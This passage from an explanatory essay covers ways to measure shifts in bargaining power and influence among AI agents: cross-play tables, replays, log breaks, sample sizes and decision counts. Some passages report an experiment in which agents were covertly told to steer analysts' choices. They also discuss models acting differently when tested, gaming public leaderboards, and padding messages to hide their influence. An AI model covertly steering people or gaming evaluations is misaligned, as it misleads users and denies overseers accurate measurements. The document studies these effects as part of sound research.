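The terms measure, in order, how much the agent loses by misreading the opponent, how much it loses to uncertainty that no reader of the evidence could avoid, and how much it loses by not acting well on what it knows. If an upgrade shrinks only the last term, the agent has become better at using information but no better at reading people or other agents. "Best" here means best against this simulator.

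A system's score against fixed simulated opponents measures its skill rather than its power in today's market. If systems A and B improve at the same rate, A's score against the simulator will rise while its share of the surplus in dealings with B stays the same.

### A repeated cross-play table

Repeating a full cross-play table shows how the models fare against each other's current versions. In Liang and Xu's flagship table, a buyer's score and a seller's score together explained every result to within about 3 points. A researcher can track both scores over time, along with the remainder, called the pairing term. If one pair's pairing term grew in a later table while the scores stayed the same, those two models would have begun to treat each other differently, perhaps because one had learned to exploit the other's habits.

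Each score is relative to the average of the table, so a model's score can change even when its own results don't. Suppose an update makes Qwen3-Max a tougher seller, so that every buyer gets 12 points less from it, and nothing else changes. The average buyer's share falls by 4 points, and GPT-5.2's score as a seller moves from −10 to −6. GPT-5.2 then appears to be giving more away, although all its own results are the same. Keeping one old model version in every table as an anchor, with its score set to zero, prevents this.

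Liang and Xu present their tests as an audit that others can repeat when providers update their models. Their results suggest that some updates will matter much more than others. In self-play, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% across three Qwen models but only from 38% to 42% across three OpenAI models. These models differ in size as well as age, so the ranges don't predict the effect of an update, but a buyer facing a Qwen agent has more reason to retest after an update than one facing an OpenAI agent.

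The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of models. Nine models make 81 pairings, and a tenth adds 19 more, each of which needs enough runs to give a stable average. The table also covers only the prompts that the researcher used, which may differ from the ones that companies in the market use.

### Replaying saved cases with one agent swapped

Replays test a system on a company's own past cases. Suppose A wins 62% of B's orders in spring and 74% in autumn, after an upgrade to A. The orders have changed too, so a tester runs the new A on the spring orders, with the spring version of B, and finds that A wins 69%. The upgrade accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and changes in the orders and other conditions account for the other 5.

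The split depends on the starting point. If the old A wins 66% under the autumn conditions, the upgrade accounts for 8 points and the conditions for 4. The two splits differ because the new model improves most on the old one for the kind of order that has become more common. A report should give both splits, or their average.

This design requires the old versions of both agents, which a provider may have withdrawn. B's owner can partly guard against this by saving A's messages and replaying them to any later version of B. As in any replay, once the new A makes a different offer, stand-ins have to supply the other agents' reactions.

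### Breaks in live logs

An operator that can't re-run anything can still look for a jump in its logs at the date of a known change. Comparing the jump with a market that had no such change removes trends common to both:

effect = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

Anthropic used a comparison of this kind in a report on its own workforce. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, it followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, and found that the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* points out that those with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to. A provider's update gives better evidence in this respect, because it reaches all the provider's customers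 on a date that none of them chose.

C is a bad comparison for A because the two compete for the same orders. If A's share of orders rises from 50% to 55% after its upgrade, C's falls from 50% to 45%, and the formula gives an effect of 10 points, twice the real one. The comparison has to come from a separate market, such as one where the old version of A is still selling.

The size of a measured change also depends on which outcome is counted. Diario TI describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared matched groups among more than 500,000 GitHub developers as new generations of coding tools arrived. The cumulative effect was 240% on commits (individual saved changes to code), 80% on the number of projects and 30% on published releases. Similarly, A might send B three times as many messages after an upgrade but win only slightly more orders.

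Operators can test their method by pretending that the update happened on other dates. If jumps of the same size often appear when nothing changed, the jump on the real date is weak evidence that the update caused it.

### After A's upgrade

Suppose A moves to a stronger model, and tests that hold B and the orders fixed give these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of A's message on B | 27 points | 34 points |
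| A's bargaining weight | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| A's Shapley–Shubik index | 1/12 | 1/12 |

With C's offer as B's fallback, 70 of the surplus is open to negotiation. A's higher bargaining weight raises its share of that from 35 to 40.6, which raises the price from 435 to 440.6. Over 1,000 such orders, B's company would pay 5,600 more.

The influence figure means that A now gets 34 of every 100 orders because of its message, up from 27. This isn't necessarily bad for B's company. A may be describing its desks more clearly, so that B chooses them when they are the better buy. B's owner should check whether A's desks were better value than C's in the extra orders. If they weren't, the owner can have B read a plain list of products and prices instead of A's message.

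The power index stays the same because it depends on who is in the market and whose approval the rules require, not on how well anyone argues. B's owner can see from the index that the company can still replace A with C, and can look for a remedy in that option. With A's weight at 0.58, each extra 10 that C offers B raises what B gets in a deal with A by 5.8. C would need to improve its offer by about 9.7 to cancel the effect of the upgrade.

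If C left instead, A's index would rise to 1/3 and the price to 458. The price increase would be about three times the one caused by the upgrade. An operator that tracked only the index would miss the upgrade, and one that tracked only prices might attribute the increase caused by C's departure to A's model.

### How many runs it takes to see a change

Small shifts need large samples. Suppose an operator wants to notice when the share of runs in which B picks A rises from 35% to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of runs it needs in each arm, before and after, is

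n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With shares of 0.35 and 0.40,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples this number.

The rise in A's influence from 27 to 34 points is easier to detect if the operator can assume that B picks A in 35% of runs with the neutral message both times. The operator then only has to compare 62% with 69%, which takes about 720 runs for each version, or 1,440 in total. If the neutral share may also have changed, the operator has to measure it again, and the comparison needs about 1,450 runs in each of four arms, four times as many overall.

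Running both versions on the same saved orders can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that on 10% of all orders the new version wins and the old one loses, and on 5% the reverse happens. Detecting this 5-point rise then takes about 470 orders, or 940 runs, instead of 2,940. Detecting a change in bargaining weights usually takes even fewer runs, because each deal gives a number rather than a yes or no. If A's share of the negotiable surplus typically varies by 0.2 from deal to deal, about 100 deals with each version are enough to detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.58.

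Repeated checks also produce false alarms. An operator that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Dividing the 5% threshold by twelve brings the risk for the whole year back to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed from 1,470 to about 2,600.

### Who decides, people or agents

The figures companies have published so far mostly cover how people and agents share work. They are the closest thing to a public record of who makes decisions, though they don't measure power between agents.

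Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

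These averages cover the whole seven months, so they provide a baseline but don't yet show a trend. A later average could also change just because people use the tool for different tasks. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The next report should compare sessions of the same kind, or weight them by the original mix. It should also cover agents that run without a person in the session, which this one left out.

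Another series compares the working hours of AI agents and staff. Financial Express reports that agents' hours at Anthropic passed those of staff in March 2026 and reached about six times as many by August, or 19 times in its research organisations. The March and August figures aren't directly comparable because, in the wording quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the first combines autonomous and interactive agents, while the second covers interactive agents that employees direct.

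Hours worked are a poor proxy for power. Diario TI explains that Anthropic assumed 40 hours a week for each employee and added up the running time of all agents, including helpers that agents start. Splitting one job among agents that duplicate some of each other's work would raise the total, and a faster model would lower it, but neither would change who was in charge. Waiting for people took up about 80% of the time in interactive sessions, which suggests that people still controlled the pace.

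Counting decisions comes closer to measuring power, but it credits whoever made a choice even when another party caused it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. For each key decision, the experimenters secretly told the agent to favour one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The analysts picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Dahl's subtraction takes how often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it (86%) and subtracts how often they picked it when the agent favoured the other (14%), which gives the agent a power of about 72 percentage points.

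A decision count might well have credited many of these choices to the analysts. Although 77% of the analysts reused some of the agent's arguments, only 15% acknowledged the source. The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme under study to everyone, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this effect was statistically uncertain and that the agents, unlike ordinary coding agents, had instructions to push one side. The 72 points therefore show how much influence an agent can have rather than how much it usually has.

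Counts also miss the influence of unused vetoes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. In Anthropic's first figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Monitoring systems blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. Like K's record of approvals, that low rate could mean the monitors matter little, or that the agents rarely attempt anything the monitors would block.

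### How an advantage can grow

A shift in power can lead to further shifts if the winner uses its gains to improve its position. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple economy in which money moves between agents according to what they buy from each other.

Take two agents, X and Y, that share a fixed amount of money. In each round, X spends a fraction p of its money on Y's services and the rest on its own production, which keeps the money with X. Y likewise spends a fraction q on X's services. In the long run the payments in each direction are equal, so

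X's share of the money = q / (p + q)

If X spends 20% of its money on Y each round and Y spends 60% of its money on X, X's share of the total approaches 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Starting from half, its share rises to 70% after one round, then more slowly to 74% after two and 74.8% after three.

This drain changes what is worth buying. Suppose each unit of money brings X a benefit of a from its own production and b from Y's services. Its long-run benefit per round is

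q / (p + q) × [p × b + (1 − p) × a]

Spending more on Y raises the second factor if b is larger than a, but lowers the first because X ends up with less money. This benefits X only if b/a is at least 1 + 1/q. If Y spends everything on X, Y's services have to be at least twice as good as X's own. If Y spends half, they have to be at least three times as good. In another example from the same paper, a buyer does best by choosing a supplier that offers 1 unit of benefit for its money over one that offers 9.8, because the first spends half its money on the buyer's services and the other spends only 1%.

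Cai and colleagues then consider two strong agents and two weak ones, where every buyer gets more for its money from either strong agent than from either weak one. The strong agents have no reason to buy from the weak ones, so any money the weak agents spent on the strong ones would never return, and the weak agents would eventually run out. The two groups therefore don't trade in any equilibrium, and the weak agents don't benefit from the strong ones.

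That result depends on strong assumptions. The total amount of money is fixed, agents never change how they divide their spending, a loss in the distant future counts as much as one today, and prices can't adjust. If distant losses counted for less, a weak agent that would run out of money only after thirty years might reasonably buy from a strong one now. And in a real market, a weak supplier could cut its price until a strong buyer got more for its money by buying than by producing for itself, so some trade would continue.

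The model also shows a drain followed by exclusion rather than a compounding advantage, because X's services don't improve as X gets richer. An advantage compounds only when gains improve the holder's later position. This could happen if A spent its extra 5.6 per order on a better AI model, or if M ranked suppliers by past sales, so that each sale made the next more likely. M's operator could test the second possibility by giving randomly chosen suppliers the top place for a month and tracking their sales afterwards. If those suppliers still sold more than the others half a year later, their early sales would have led to later ones.

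### What can distort a series

No party sees all the logs, but an auditor could learn B's value and A's cost in confidence and publish only the bargaining weight. Publishing the weight for each deal would still let B's owner work out A's cost from the price, so averages over many deals are safer.

An auditor with good access may still be unable to publish its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. If an audit is to be repeated, the parties should agree in advance which figures the auditor will publish every time. Otherwise, a company could withhold a figure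 in the year that it rises. Outside researchers can sometimes work without the raw logs. According to Webull, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR used Anthropic's privacy-preserving research platform to study how people use Claude.

Models may also behave differently when tested. An agent's bargaining can depend on who is present, as in the experiment where a party's payout rose when a simulated user took part. If newer versions recognise tests more often, test results will drift even if behaviour in the market stays the same. Test cases built from real orders are harder to recognise. B's owner could also replace A's message with the plain price list in a random 5% of live orders to estimate A's influence without a separate test. If the test figure rises from 27 to 34 points and the live figure stays at 27, the upgrade has mainly changed what A does in tests.

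Once a measure affects sales or regulation, companies will try to improve their scores. The fixed opponents described earlier have a public leaderboard, so providers could train their models to beat them. Researchers can keep some opponents secret and watch for models that improve only against the public ones. Influence scores can also be manipulated. A test that removes one message at a time misses the influence of redundant messages, so A could lower its score by sending every argument twice, unless the tester removes both copies together.

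When a model classifies decisions from transcripts, as in Anthropic's decision counts, a new version of that model may classify the same decision differently, which can look like a change in the agents. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the terms of each deal, and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 300 of the negotiations. The two models' results always matched on whether there was a deal, and differed on the payment in one of 276 deals. Judging who really made a decision is harder than identifying a payment, so measurements of decisions over time need this check more.

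Finally, an agent's average share can change because its counterparties do. Suppose seller A wins 50% of the surplus in deals with strong buyers and 70% in deals with weak ones. If weak buyers grow from 20% to 60% of its customers, its average rises from 54% to 62% even though neither A nor any buyer has changed. Reporting results for a fixed panel of buyers alongside the overall average separates changes in A's power from changes in its mix of buyers. The panel will need new members occasionally, and some buyers may leave because they kept getting bad deals, so researchers should record who leaves and what terms they were getting.

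Some such changes reflect real shifts in power. If a third supplier enters the office-equipment market, A's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 1/12 to 1/30, although A itself hasn't changed. A study of A's skill would need to adjust for the new supplier, but B's company does depend less on A than before.
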